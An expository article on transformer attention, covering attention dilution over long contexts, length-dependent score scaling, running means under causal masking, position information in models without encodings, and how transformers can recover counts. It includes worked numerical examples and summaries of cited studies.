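Average-hard attention can average because it divides its weight equally among tied positions. Lin and Barcelo compare it with unique-hard attention, which gives all its weight to the leftmost tied position and so can only copy. Transformers with unique-hard attention cannot decide whether a string contains more a's than b's, whatever position information they receive. Lin and Barcelo also discuss a third class, which allows average-hard attention only where it is uniform, and think it may approximate real softmax transformers well. Unrestricted average-hard attention is less realistic in one respect, because its copies stay equally sharp at any length, unlike those of a softmax head.

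### How a copy decays into an average

Take one target token that leads all the others by $d$. Setting $k = 1$ in the formula gives

$$a = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1} .$$

The numerator is fixed, while every further token adds 1 to the denominator. This is dilution, the shrinking of one token's effect on an average as more tokens enter it. Solving for $d$ gives the lead that the target needs for a weight of $p$:

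$$d = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

| Tokens $n$ | Weight with $d = 5$ | Weight with $d = 10$ | Lead needed for weight 0.5 | Lead needed for weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

If one token's attention score leads the others by 5, a head copies that token well from among 100 tokens but is close to averaging over 10,000. To copy equally well, the head needs a lead about 2.3 larger for every tenfold increase in length.

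Competing tokens do not all have the same score in practice. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, give the general form, $a = 1/(1 + (n-1)\,\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average of $e^{-g}$ over the other tokens and $g$ is how far each one's score falls below the target's. A few tokens with scores close to the target's can therefore lower $a$ more than thousands with much lower scores. Singh and colleagues trained one-head models to copy the token one, two or three places before the end of sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, then tested them on sequences of up to 48. With rotary position encoding, the average attention always peaked at the correct place, but the peak became lower as the sequences grew. Accuracy on the one-place task fell from 1.00 to 0.83. $1/a$ grew roughly linearly with length ($R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.94), as the formula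 predicts if $\bar r$ stays roughly constant. The slope for the two-place task, 0.0067, corresponds to the target's score leading the others by 5.0.

The formula also holds over a much larger range. *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) reports the share of capacity that an attention variant with a softmax gate gives to relevant tokens rather than filler. This share was 99.2% at 128 tokens, 67.3% at 8,192 and 6.6% at 262,144. If we fit the formula's one free constant to the middle figure, it predicts 99.2% at the shortest length and 6.0% at the longest. The variant's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 84.0% to 3.5% across these lengths.

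Training could in principle avoid the problem by producing larger leads, but any given model has a limit on how large they can be. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves this using the averaging property itself. A finite vocabulary gives a finite, and therefore bounded, set of starting vectors. A feed-forward layer is continuous, so it maps a bounded region to another bounded region. An attention head returns convex combinations of its values, so its output stays within their convex hull however many tokens it reads. After any number of layers, the queries and keys, and therefore the scores, have bounds that do not depend on $n$. If $\delta$ is the largest possible difference between two scores, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so in a long enough text every head spreads its attention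 over many tokens.

The theorem does not give a specific length at which a head must average, because that length depends exponentially on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, in Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At that length, a head with a $\delta$ of 5.69 can give no token a weight above 0.07, so it can only average over many tokens. A head with a $\delta$ of 14.78 can give one token a weight of up to 0.998, which is enough to copy from it.

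They also trained a small model with one head to report a property of the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Dilution is probably only part of the reason for the drop. As more items come from the same distribution, the second-largest gets closer to the largest, so the lead shrinks while the number of competitors grows. Sharpening the softmax when the attention was too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

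### Scaling the scores with length

If the lead must grow like $\ln n$, the model can multiply the scores by $\ln n$. Chiang and Cholak (2022) proposed this in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* and tested it on translation. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

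With a multiplier of $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a constant, $e^d$ becomes $e^{s d \ln n} = n^{sd}$, and the target's weight is

$$a = \frac{n^{sd}}{n^{sd} + n - 1} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{1 - sd}} .$$

As the text grows, the weight now approaches one if $sd$ is above 1 and zero if it is below 1. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) used this formula to replace the softmax, with a learned $s$ for each head. With $s = 0.43$ and a lead of 5, the weight is 0.995 at 100 tokens and above 0.9999 at 10,000. Nakanishi's 162-million-parameter language models, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, could retrieve a planted fact reasonably well from texts about ten times as long.

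*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified layer in which every token scores 1 with itself and some $\rho < 1$ with each of the others, giving it a lead of $1 - \rho$. When the scores are multiplied by $\gamma \ln n$, the output in the limit of long texts is the plain mean of all tokens if $\gamma < 1/(1-\rho)$, and an unchanged copy of the token itself if $\gamma$ is larger. Useful mixing in this layer happens only at the boundary. The switch is this abrupt because all the competing tokens have equal scores. When the paper lets the similarities vary, a range of intermediate multipliers appears between the two extremes. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) treats the context as random and describes attention at the critical scale as concentrated on a bounded number of tokens that still depend on the content.

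Whether $\ln n$ is the right factor depends on how the competitors' scores are distributed. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) defines $N(t)$ as the number of tokens whose scores lie within $t$ of the top score, including the top one. The critical multiplier is the largest value of $\ln N(t)/t$ over all $t$. If all competitors trail by the same $d$, this is $\ln n / d$, which agrees with Nakanishi's threshold. If the scores are random draws from a normal distribution, the critical multiplier grows only like $\sqrt{\ln n}$, because the largest draw moves further from the bulk as $n$ grows. In the paper's tests, Qwen-7B, run beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, predicted text best with a multiplier that grew like $(\ln n)^2$ or slightly faster. A GPT-style model with 124 million parameters that learned its own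 multiplier for each length ended up near $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

A single factor for the whole model also treats averaging heads and copying heads alike, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads differ too much in the sharpness they need for one factor to suit them all. Multiplying equal scores leaves them equal, but a trained head that averages selected tokens rarely gives them exactly equal scores. Two matching tokens whose scores differ by 0.2 split their combined weight 55 to 45. With $s = 0.43$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the multiplier is about 4 and the split becomes 69 to 31. The factor that keeps copying heads from averaging therefore also pushes averaging heads towards copying. *SSA* (2025) reports this failure in an ordinary softmax, where inputs of large magnitude can draw almost all the attention to one token, whether or not it is relevant.

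Scaling also cannot help a head whose highest score is in the wrong place. Zhu and Chiang (*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, October 2026) trained one-layer models with $\ln n$ scaling on strings of up to 51 binary digits and tested them on strings of 511. Models that had to return the first digit were right every time, but those that had to return the digit at a position $k$ given in the input were right only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In the second task the scores must peak at $k$ for every $k$, and small errors in the learned parameters shift the peak by amounts that grow with $k$ and $k^2$. Changing the score formula to remove the $k^2$ term raised accuracy to 85%.

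Both failures appear together in a language model that searches long texts. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name which of 256 documents in its context answers a query, then tested it with up to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens. They split the output of layer 19, where the model selects its answer, into the part from the correct document and the part from all the others.

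| Documents | Correct document's share of layer output | Length of layer output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 47.5 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 45.4 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.0 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 36.9 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.2% |

The output shrinks by only about a third while its content changes almost completely, from something close to a copy of the correct document into an average of irrelevant ones. Its length would therefore give later layers little indication of the error. The scores also get worse. At 500 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked the correct document first for 98% of queries. This fell to 33% at 5,000 documents and 8% at 10,000, so at the largest size the correct document often had no lead to amplify.

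Multiplying the scores by a learned constant times $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of documents, raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The correct document's share of the attention weight in layer 19 rose tenfold, but only to 0.019. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, as in the gpt-oss models, raised accuracy to only 2.5%, because such a constant can shrink a head's output but cannot restore the correct document's weight. Gollapudi and colleagues reached 18.8% without changing the softmax formula. They used the scores at layer 16 to choose 256 documents and hid the rest from the later layers, which reduces $n$.

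## Running means across positions

Under the causal mask, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a single head with uniform attention writes the mean over a different prefix at each position. These means form a running mean, and the model computes them all in one pass.

### The construction

Yang and colleagues list the recipe under the name "Average". Set the query and key matrices to zero and the value matrix to the identity. Every score on the prefix is then zero, and equal scores give equal weights:

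$$a_{t,i} = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \le t} x_i .$$

Suppose one component of the residual stream holds the numbers 2, 4, 9 and 1 at four positions. With the attention weights written as a matrix, one row per reading position, the head computes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \\ 9 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \\ 5 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

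The zeros in the upper right come from the causal mask. Without it, all four positions would receive 4, the mean of the whole sequence.

The keys need not be zero, because a zero query has a dot product of zero with any key. Arbitrary queries also work if all the keys are identical, as in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023). The scores can then differ from one reading position to the next, but they are equal within each prefix.

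### The same numbers from a recurrence

A program that reads the numbers one at a time would compute the running mean differently. The total after $t$ numbers is $t\,m_t = (t-1)\,m_{t-1} + x_t$, and dividing by $t$ gives

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - m_{t-1}}{t} .$$

| Position $t$ | Number $x_t$ | Recurrent update | Attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + (2 − 0)/1 = 2 | 2/1 = 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 + (4 − 2)/2 = 3 | (2 + 4)/2 = 3 |
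| 3 | 9 | 3 + (9 − 3)/3 = 5 | (2 + 4 + 9)/3 = 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 + (1 − 5)/4 = 4 | (2 + 4 + 9 + 1)/4 = 4 |

The recurrence carries the last mean and the number of items so far from one position to the next, but the attention head carries nothing. At position 4 the head averages all four values again. It doesn't use the 5 that it wrote at position 3, because all positions in a layer read the layer's input and the 5 is part of the layer's output. For 1,000 tokens, the head weights 500,500 values in total, while the recurrence makes 1,000 updates. When a model generates text, it usually caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to compute those vectors again, but it still has to average over them.

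The difference matters for experiments on a model's internals. If a researcher overwrites the 5 at position 3 with an 8, the recurrence gives 8 + (1 − 8)/4 = 6.25 at the next step, while the attention head still writes 4.

Any softmax head can be rewritten as a recurrence if its query is held fixed. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, do this with two accumulators, which start at zero and change with each new token:

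$$N \leftarrow N + e^{s_i} v_i, \qquad D \leftarrow D + e^{s_i}, \qquad \text{output} = N/D .$$

In the example, $N$ takes the values 2, 6, 15, 16 and $D$ the values 1, 2, 3, 4. This computation therefore produces the running total $N$ as an intermediate result, but the head outputs only the quotient $N/D$. One such pair of accumulators is enough when the head's queries are all zero, but an ordinary head's query changes from position to position, so an exact recurrence needs a pair for every possible query. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) avoids listing the queries by expanding the exponential as an infinite series, but this gives infinitely many recurrences with ever larger states.

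Some recurrent networks use this pair as their memory. The network in *Machine Learning on Sequential Data Using a Recurrent Weighted Average* (2017) gives each item a weight when it arrives and keeps a running weighted average, so the computation per step does not grow with the length of the sequence. However, later items cannot change the relative weights of earlier ones, whereas a later query in a transformer can give a large weight to a token that every earlier query gave little weight.

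### How the model stores the mean

Suppose the value matrix reads a single number $x_i$ from each position. The head's output at $t$ is then $m_t u$, where the vector $u$ depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ but not on $t$. For the comma-averaging head described earlier, $m_t$ is the proportion of commas in the prefix.

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the direction that stores a running mean is known in advance. One of its example programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input embeddings. A feed-forward layer writes 1 to the thirteenth dimension, is_x, wherever the token is an x. An attention head then averages is_x over the tokens up to and including the current one and writes the result to the last dimension,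 frac_prevs. For "xacx" the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In a trained model, the direction isn't labeled and usually doesn't line up with a single coordinate, so researchers search for it with a linear probe, a linear model trained to read a quantity from internal activations.

Real models add two complications, the start token and layer normalisation. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) handles both in a proof that ordinary softmax transformers can run a family of counting programs. Its uniform head also attends to the start token, so after $i$ tokens of text it stores a count $C(i)$ as $C(i)/(i+1)$. If the start token has the value 0 and the numbers 2, 4, 9 and 1 follow it, the stored means are 1, 2, 3.75 and 3.2. Yang and Chiang also store every number twice, once with each sign, so that the components of the vector always average to zero. Layer normalisation then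 only rescales the whole vector, by a factor that can differ between positions. Tracr leaves out layer normalisation.

### A sum over layers and a mean over positions

People often describe the residual stream as a running sum, which makes it easy to assume that it accumulates totals along the text. The sum runs over layers at a single position:

$$h_t^{(L)} = e_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FF}_t^{(\ell)} \right),$$

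where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and the two terms in brackets are what the attention layer and the feed-forward layer of block $\ell$ add at position $t$. The residual stream at position $t-1$ does not appear in the sum and can contribute only through the weighted means in the attention terms.

Adding layers does not turn the mean into a total. If a second block contains another copy of the averaging head, reading the same four numbers and writing in the same direction, the stream holds 4, 6, 10 and 8, which is twice the running mean. The totals are 2, 6, 15 and 16. If the second head instead averages what the first one wrote, it produces a mean of means, which is 2, 2.5, 3.33 and 3.5. Early tokens get more weight because they are part of more of the means. At position 4, the first number has a weight of 0.52 and the last 0.06.

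The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns that although every term in the sum has a weight of one, later terms depend nonlinearly on earlier ones. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream halfway through the network, for example to raise a stored mean, the later layers' outputs also change, so the final vector does not simply change by the amount added.

### Four kinds of running mean

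Uniform attention gives the plain mean. Other patterns of scores give other means, here for the same four numbers.

| Kind | Scores on the prefix | Weights at position 4 | Output at positions 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | All equal | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2, 3, 5, 4 |
| Selective (even numbers) | Much higher for even numbers | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| Windowed (last two) | Equal in the window, −∞ outside it | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 3, 6.5, 5 |
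| Recency-weighted | Lower by 0.5 for each step back | 0.102, 0.167, 0.276, 0.455 | 2, 3.24, 6.16, 3.81 |

The zeros in the selective row are approximate. Tracr's programming language, RASP, has an idealised version of attention called select-aggregate. A program states which positions each position selects, and the operation averages the values at those positions, returning 0 if there are none. A softmax head cannot select nothing, so Tracr's compiled models need a start token to reproduce arbitrary selections.

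Attention can compute a windowed mean if the mask gives scores of minus infinity to tokens more than a fixed distance back, as well as to future tokens. Many recent models use this sliding-window attention in some layers to save computation.

For a recency-weighted mean, the scores must fall with distance. ALiBi, a method that Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed as a replacement for position vectors, subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ for each step between the two tokens. If content scores are all equal, the weights are

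$$a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{-\beta (t-i)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} e^{-\beta k}} .$$

Each token has $e^{-\beta}$ times the weight of the token after it, so the weights decay exponentially. In a long text the denominator approaches $1/(1-e^{-\beta})$, and the head computes an exponential moving average, $m_t = e^{-\beta} m_{t-1} + (1-e^{-\beta})\,x_t$. Press and colleagues fixed the slopes in advance, using 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 for eight heads. The newest token has a weight of 0.39 in the steepest head and 0.004 in the shallowest. The effective number of tokens averaged, measured as one over the sum of the squared weights, is about 4 for the steepest head and 512 for the shallowest.

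Trained heads also have content scores, which the softmax turns into an extra factor on each weight, so an ALiBi head usually computes a selective mean that fades with distance. A 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens predicted texts of 2,048 tokens as well as a model with sinusoidal position vectors trained at the full length. Distant text may have contributed little to this result. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* points out that later work reproduced ALiBi's performance on long texts with a mask that hid every token beyond a fixed window.

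Rotary encoding can also weight recent tokens more heavily. According to the survey in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026), trained rotary heads tend to rely either on slowly rotating components, which barely change the score with distance, or on fast ones, which create a strong preference for recent tokens.

### Dilution in a running mean

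The recurrence shows that a new token changes the plain mean by $(x_t - m_{t-1})/t$. Every token then has weight $1/t$, so changing any one value by 1 changes the mean by $1/t$. Prefixes of length $t$ with $k$ and $k+1$ commas therefore have proportions only $1/t$ apart, which is 0.1 at 10 tokens, 0.001 at 1,000 and 0.00001 at 100,000. A later layer that must tell the two counts apart has to detect this shrinking difference, while any noise from other heads stays the same size.

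Finite precision sets a limit even without noise. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so beyond about 2,000 tokens two successive counts can round to the same proportion, assuming a single coordinate holds it. Nowak and colleagues point out that the sums inside attention can also lose small increments to rounding. In the 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a denominator that adds up ones from left to right would stop growing there, although implementations often use higher precision for this step. Nowak and colleagues prove that with any fixed precision, left-to-right summation and no position encoding, no transformer can decide whether an arbitrarily long text contains an even number of some token, however many layers and heads it has.

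Veličković and colleagues proved that the same decline affects every softmax head that reads the whole prefix with bounded scores. Windowed and recency-weighted heads avoid it, but they give little or no weight to distant tokens. A 64-token window gives each token in it a weight of 1/64 at any text length, and the newest token's weight under ALiBi settles at $1-e^{-\beta}$. A token 1,000 steps back has no weight in that window and about 0.00008 in ALiBi's shallowest head, less than a tenth of its weight in a plain mean over the same 1,000 tokens. A single head therefore cannot both count over a whole document and stay sensitive to each token, which matters for what small trained models can learn about counting.

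### How averaging reveals position

Dividing by $t$ also has a statistical effect. If the values are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_t) = \frac{1}{t^2} \sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{Var}(x_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{t} .$$

The typical size of the running mean thus falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, reaching a quarter of its initial size by position 16. A later layer can in principle estimate the position from this size alone, even if the model has no position encoding.

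Such models do learn about position. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained language models without encodings and then probed each layer. Probes of the first layer did no better than a random baseline, but the models became position-aware within four layers. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) traced the information to the shrinking variance. It fed random vectors to an untrained transformer with random weights, and trained only a small probe to predict each vector's position among 512. The probe did much better than guessing, and better still when it read from deeper models.

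With the usual random initialisation, the attention scores are small. Chi and colleagues calculated that their variance is 0.0079 in a model with 768 dimensions and 12 heads, so attention is almost uniform and every head computes something close to a running mean. They proved that each component of the attention layer's output at position $t$ then has variance $d^2\sigma^4/t$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$, here 0.02, is the standard deviation of the initial weights and inputs.

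Layer normalisation does not remove this signal. The stream holds the sum of the token's own vector, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the attention output. By these formulas, the attention output accounts for a share $d^2\sigma^2/(d^2\sigma^2 + t)$ of the total variance, which is 70% at position 100 and 32% at position 512. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector, so it leaves that share unchanged.

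The same calculation explains why BERT needs position encodings. Each of its positions averages over the entire text, so the variance is the same everywhere. The calculation also predicts that late positions are hard to tell apart. The variances at positions $t$ and $t+1$ differ by only $\sigma^2/(t(t+1))$, while the squared length of a mean with 768 independent, normally distributed components varies by about 5% from one text to another. Position 500 therefore looks much like position 475 or 525.

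Independence is a strong assumption for real text. If every pair of values has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is $\sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/t\right)$, which levels off at $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance is $0.19\sigma^2$ at position 10, $0.109\sigma^2$ at position 100 and $0.101\sigma^2$ at position 1,000. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove the extreme case in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. If all tokens are identical and the model has no position encoding, the output is the same at every position, because the mean of any number of equal values is that value.

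Chi and colleagues checked a trained model without encodings and found the predicted decline in variance in its lowest layer but not in the higher ones. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found a second signal that holds up better under training. Nearby prefixes share most of their tokens, so their means point in similar directions. For independent values, the cosine similarity between the means at positions $s < t$ is $\sqrt{s/t}$. Zuo and colleagues trained small models on tasks such as addition and reversing digits, with inputs of up to 22 tokens. They compared pairs of positions with a third and measured how often the closer one also had the more similar vector. The rate was about half for the embeddings, which is chance level, and at least 80% after the first layer on all four tasks. When they ranked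 positions by vector length instead, the order broke down much more in trained models, and in one example the last layer reversed it.

Either signal can be constructed deliberately. The head in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* averages a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. The running mean is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which is exactly $1/t$, with no noise from the text. A feed-forward layer can turn this into $t$, and a later head with the query $(1, -t)$ and keys $(i, 1)$ then gets the score $i - t$, which is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1. Yang and colleagues show how to mark the first position without a start token, if the positions carry alternating signs −1, +1, −1, +1. The running mean with its sign reversed is 1, 0, 1/3, 0 and so on, and only the first position exceeds 1/3.

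Studies disagree about how well models without encodings work in practice. The same 2023 paper reports that three models of about a billion parameters, one with rotary encoding, one with ALiBi and one with no encoding, predicted code about equally well at their training length. The one without encoding still did well on texts almost twice as long. Gelberg and colleagues found that models without encodings did worse than rotary models throughout training. They attribute this to slow learning, because embeddings start out nearly alike, so attention starts out nearly uniform and the gradients that would make it depend on position are small. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models without encodings scored close to zero on synthetic reasoning tasks. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that they did poorly at finding an earlier copy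 of the current token, despite an extensive search for good training settings. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Predicting ordinary text depends mostly on nearby tokens, and approximate positions may be enough for that, while the synthetic tasks need exact positions.

The similarity signal also fades with length. At position 30, vectors 10 tokens apart have a cosine similarity of 0.82 under the formula above, but at position 1,000 it is 0.995, almost the same as for immediate neighbours. Dawes and colleagues show that windowed means do not have this problem. With uniform weights in a window of $w$ tokens, two outputs $k$ tokens apart have a similarity of $1 - k/w$ anywhere in the text, as long as their windows overlap. For a window of 128 and a distance of 10, the similarity is 0.92.

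They argue that this explains why some recent models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, work without position encodings in the layers that read the whole text. Other layers in these models mix nearby tokens through a sliding window or a gated linear recurrence, and leave a trace of relative distance in the residual stream. In hybrid models of about 350 million parameters, the trace was present before training, grew stronger during training, and appeared in the attention scores of the layers without encodings. Smaller windows gave a stronger trace and a lower loss.

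## Recovering a running total from a running mean

A running total is the running mean multiplied by the number of tokens in the average. For the numbers 2, 4, 9 and 1, the running means 2, 3, 5 and 4 correspond to the totals 2, 6, 15 and 16. An attention head supplies the mean, so the model must either get the token count from elsewhere or do its task without the total.

### The argument that transformers cannot count

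A softmax head returns a weighted average, which keeps the proportions of a text but loses its quantity. For example, half of the digits in both "10" and "1100" are ones. Only attention moves information between positions, so later layers cannot get the quantity back from the heads' output alone. In a well-known argument, this means that transformers cannot recover a running total from a running mean. That conclusion follows only if nothing else in the model carries information about quantity.

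*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) turned the argument into a proposition that a transformer "without positional encodings and a causal attention mechanism" cannot count. Here "without" applies to both items, so the proposition is not about causal models. The proof concerns a model with no position encodings and no causal mask, in which every position attends to the whole text.

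The proof takes a text with $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones. All the zeros start with the same vector, so they all produce the same query. Let $a$ be the exponentiated score between a zero and another zero, and $b$ the one between a zero and a one. The total weight that a zero gives to the zeros is

$$\frac{n_0\,a}{n_0\,a + n_1\,b} = \frac{a}{a + (n_1/n_0)\,b} ,$$

which depends on the ratio $n_1/n_0$ and on nothing else about the two numbers. After the attention layer, all the zeros therefore share one new vector and all the ones share another, and both depend only on the ratio. Feed-forward layers and layer normalisation work on each position separately, so they turn equal vectors into equal vectors. The next layer again finds $n_0$ copies of one vector and $n_1$ copies of another, and the same reasoning applies. However deep the model is, "10" and "1100" end with the same pair of vectors.

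The proof also requires every kind of token to become more frequent in the same proportion, a condition missing from the proposition. A start token breaks this condition because, with one start token in front, "10" has one start token for its single 1, while "1100" has one for its two 1s.

The causal mask also helps, but less reliably. A uniform head still returns a mean of 0.5 at the last position of both "10" and "1100". But the running means are 1 and 0.5 in "10", and 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 in "1100", so a second uniform head that averages them gets 0.75 for "10" and 0.79 for "1100". This fails when a text consists only of ones, because without position encodings or a start token, every position then holds the same vector, as Gelberg and colleagues proved for identical tokens.

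Barbero and colleagues accept that masks and position encodings make counting possible, but argue that they also make it hard to learn. Their reason is that the number of ones in a text is the same in any order, but a causal model treats each order differently, and the number of orders grows factorially with length. This claim about training looks weaker given that a head needs only equal scores to return exactly the same mean at the last position for every order.

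### Long texts that differ by one token

Another theorem in the same paper does apply to causal models with feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. Suppose two texts are identical except that the second repeats the final token once more. As the texts grow, the vectors at their last positions become arbitrarily close, provided that the influence of the position encodings fades to zero with distance. The two final tokens are identical, so they start with the same vector, and one extra copy among $n$ tokens barely changes a head's output when $n$ is large. The difference stays small through each further layer. With finite precision, the two vectors eventually become indistinguishable, so the model gives the same count for both texts and is wrong about at least one.

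Barbero and colleagues measured this effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a string of ones. For strings that differed by a single one, the gap between the last-layer vectors was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. The gap shrank more slowly when the strings contained random digits. The theorem does not strictly cover Gemma, because the influence of its rotary encoding does not fade with distance, but the measurements show the same trend. In a related copying task, placing a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

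They also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 four tasks: adding up a row of ones, counting ones in a string of ones, counting ones in a random string that was about 70% ones, and counting how often a word occurred in a sentence. Errors grew quickly with length, even when they prompted the model to break the problem down. The model answered 100 far more often than anything else, which suggests that it was guessing a familiar number. These results are consistent with the theorem but don't show that it explains the errors, because a model that had never learned to count would also guess.

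### Multiplying by the position

The most direct way to recover the total is to give the model position information, which the proposition rules out. If the residual stream at position $t$ holds both the running mean $m_t$ and the number $t$, the total is their product, $t\,m_t$.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses this step in a hand-built forecasting model. The model receives input-output pairs that follow one linear rule up to an unknown point and a different one afterwards, and it must predict the next output. One uniform head computes running averages of the products needed for regression. A feed-forward layer then multiplies these averages by the position to recover the totals.

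The construction needs totals because subtracting the total at position $k$ from the total at position $t$ gives the sum of the numbers from position $k+1$ to $t$. In the example, the last two numbers sum to 16 − 6 = 10. Subtracting means does not give the mean of the numbers in between. The means at positions 4 and 2 are 4 and 3, which differ by 1, but the mean of the last two numbers is 5. Additional heads in the model fetch the stored total at each possible change point, and a feed-forward layer subtracts it from the latest total to get the sum of the data after the change.

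The multiplication is harder than it looks. A feed-forward layer with the function $\max(0,x)$ can compute only functions made of flat pieces, and the product of two variables is curved. Yang and colleagues give an approximation for layers that use GELU, a smooth relative of $\max(0,x)$ that behaves like a quadratic near zero:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\bigl(\mathrm{GELU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(y)\bigr) = xy + \text{error}, \qquad |\text{error}| \le \tfrac14\,(|x|+|y|)^3 .$$

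The error is small only for small inputs. To multiply the mean 4 by the position 4, the layer can divide both by 100, multiply them, and scale the product by 10,000. The bound then guarantees a total between 14.7 and 17.3. Dividing by 1,000 narrows the range to 15.87–16.13, but the layer must then scale the product, and any noise in it, by a million.

An exact alternative follows from Yang and colleagues' recipe for conditional statements. Suppose that the mean lies between 0 and 1, as the proportion of commas does, and that the stream has a separate component $g_j$ for each position $j$, equal to 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. Then

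$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} j\,\max(0,\; m_t + g_j - 1) = t\,m_t ,$$

because only the term with $j = t$ is above zero. This takes one hidden unit per position, and it returns zero for any position beyond $N$.

The theorem of Dudley and colleagues has a similar limit. It guarantees that, for any maximum sequence length and any tolerance, some transformer approximates the best possible forecast to within that tolerance, but it doesn't cover sequences longer than the maximum. They also trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 30 pairs, and the models matched the ideal statistical baselines. This shows that transformers can learn to adapt to a change, but not that these models do it by multiplying means by positions.

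### Dividing by the start token's share

A start token makes position encodings unnecessary for recovering the total. If a uniform head attends to a start token with value 0 followed by $t$ numbers that sum to $S_t$, it outputs $S_t/(t+1)$. The weight on the start token is $1/(t+1)$, so dividing the output by this weight gives $S_t$.

| Position $t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
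| Mean including the start token | 1 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.2 |
| Start token's share | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Mean divided by share | 2 | 6 | 15 | 16 |

A head outputs values, not weights, so it also needs the value component described earlier, which is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. The average of this component is the start token's share of the attention. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) uses the same method in models without a causal mask, where one uniform head outputs several counts and the share of a special token, all over the same denominator. This construction works in the setting of Barbero and colleagues' proposition, since it uses neither a mask nor position encodings.

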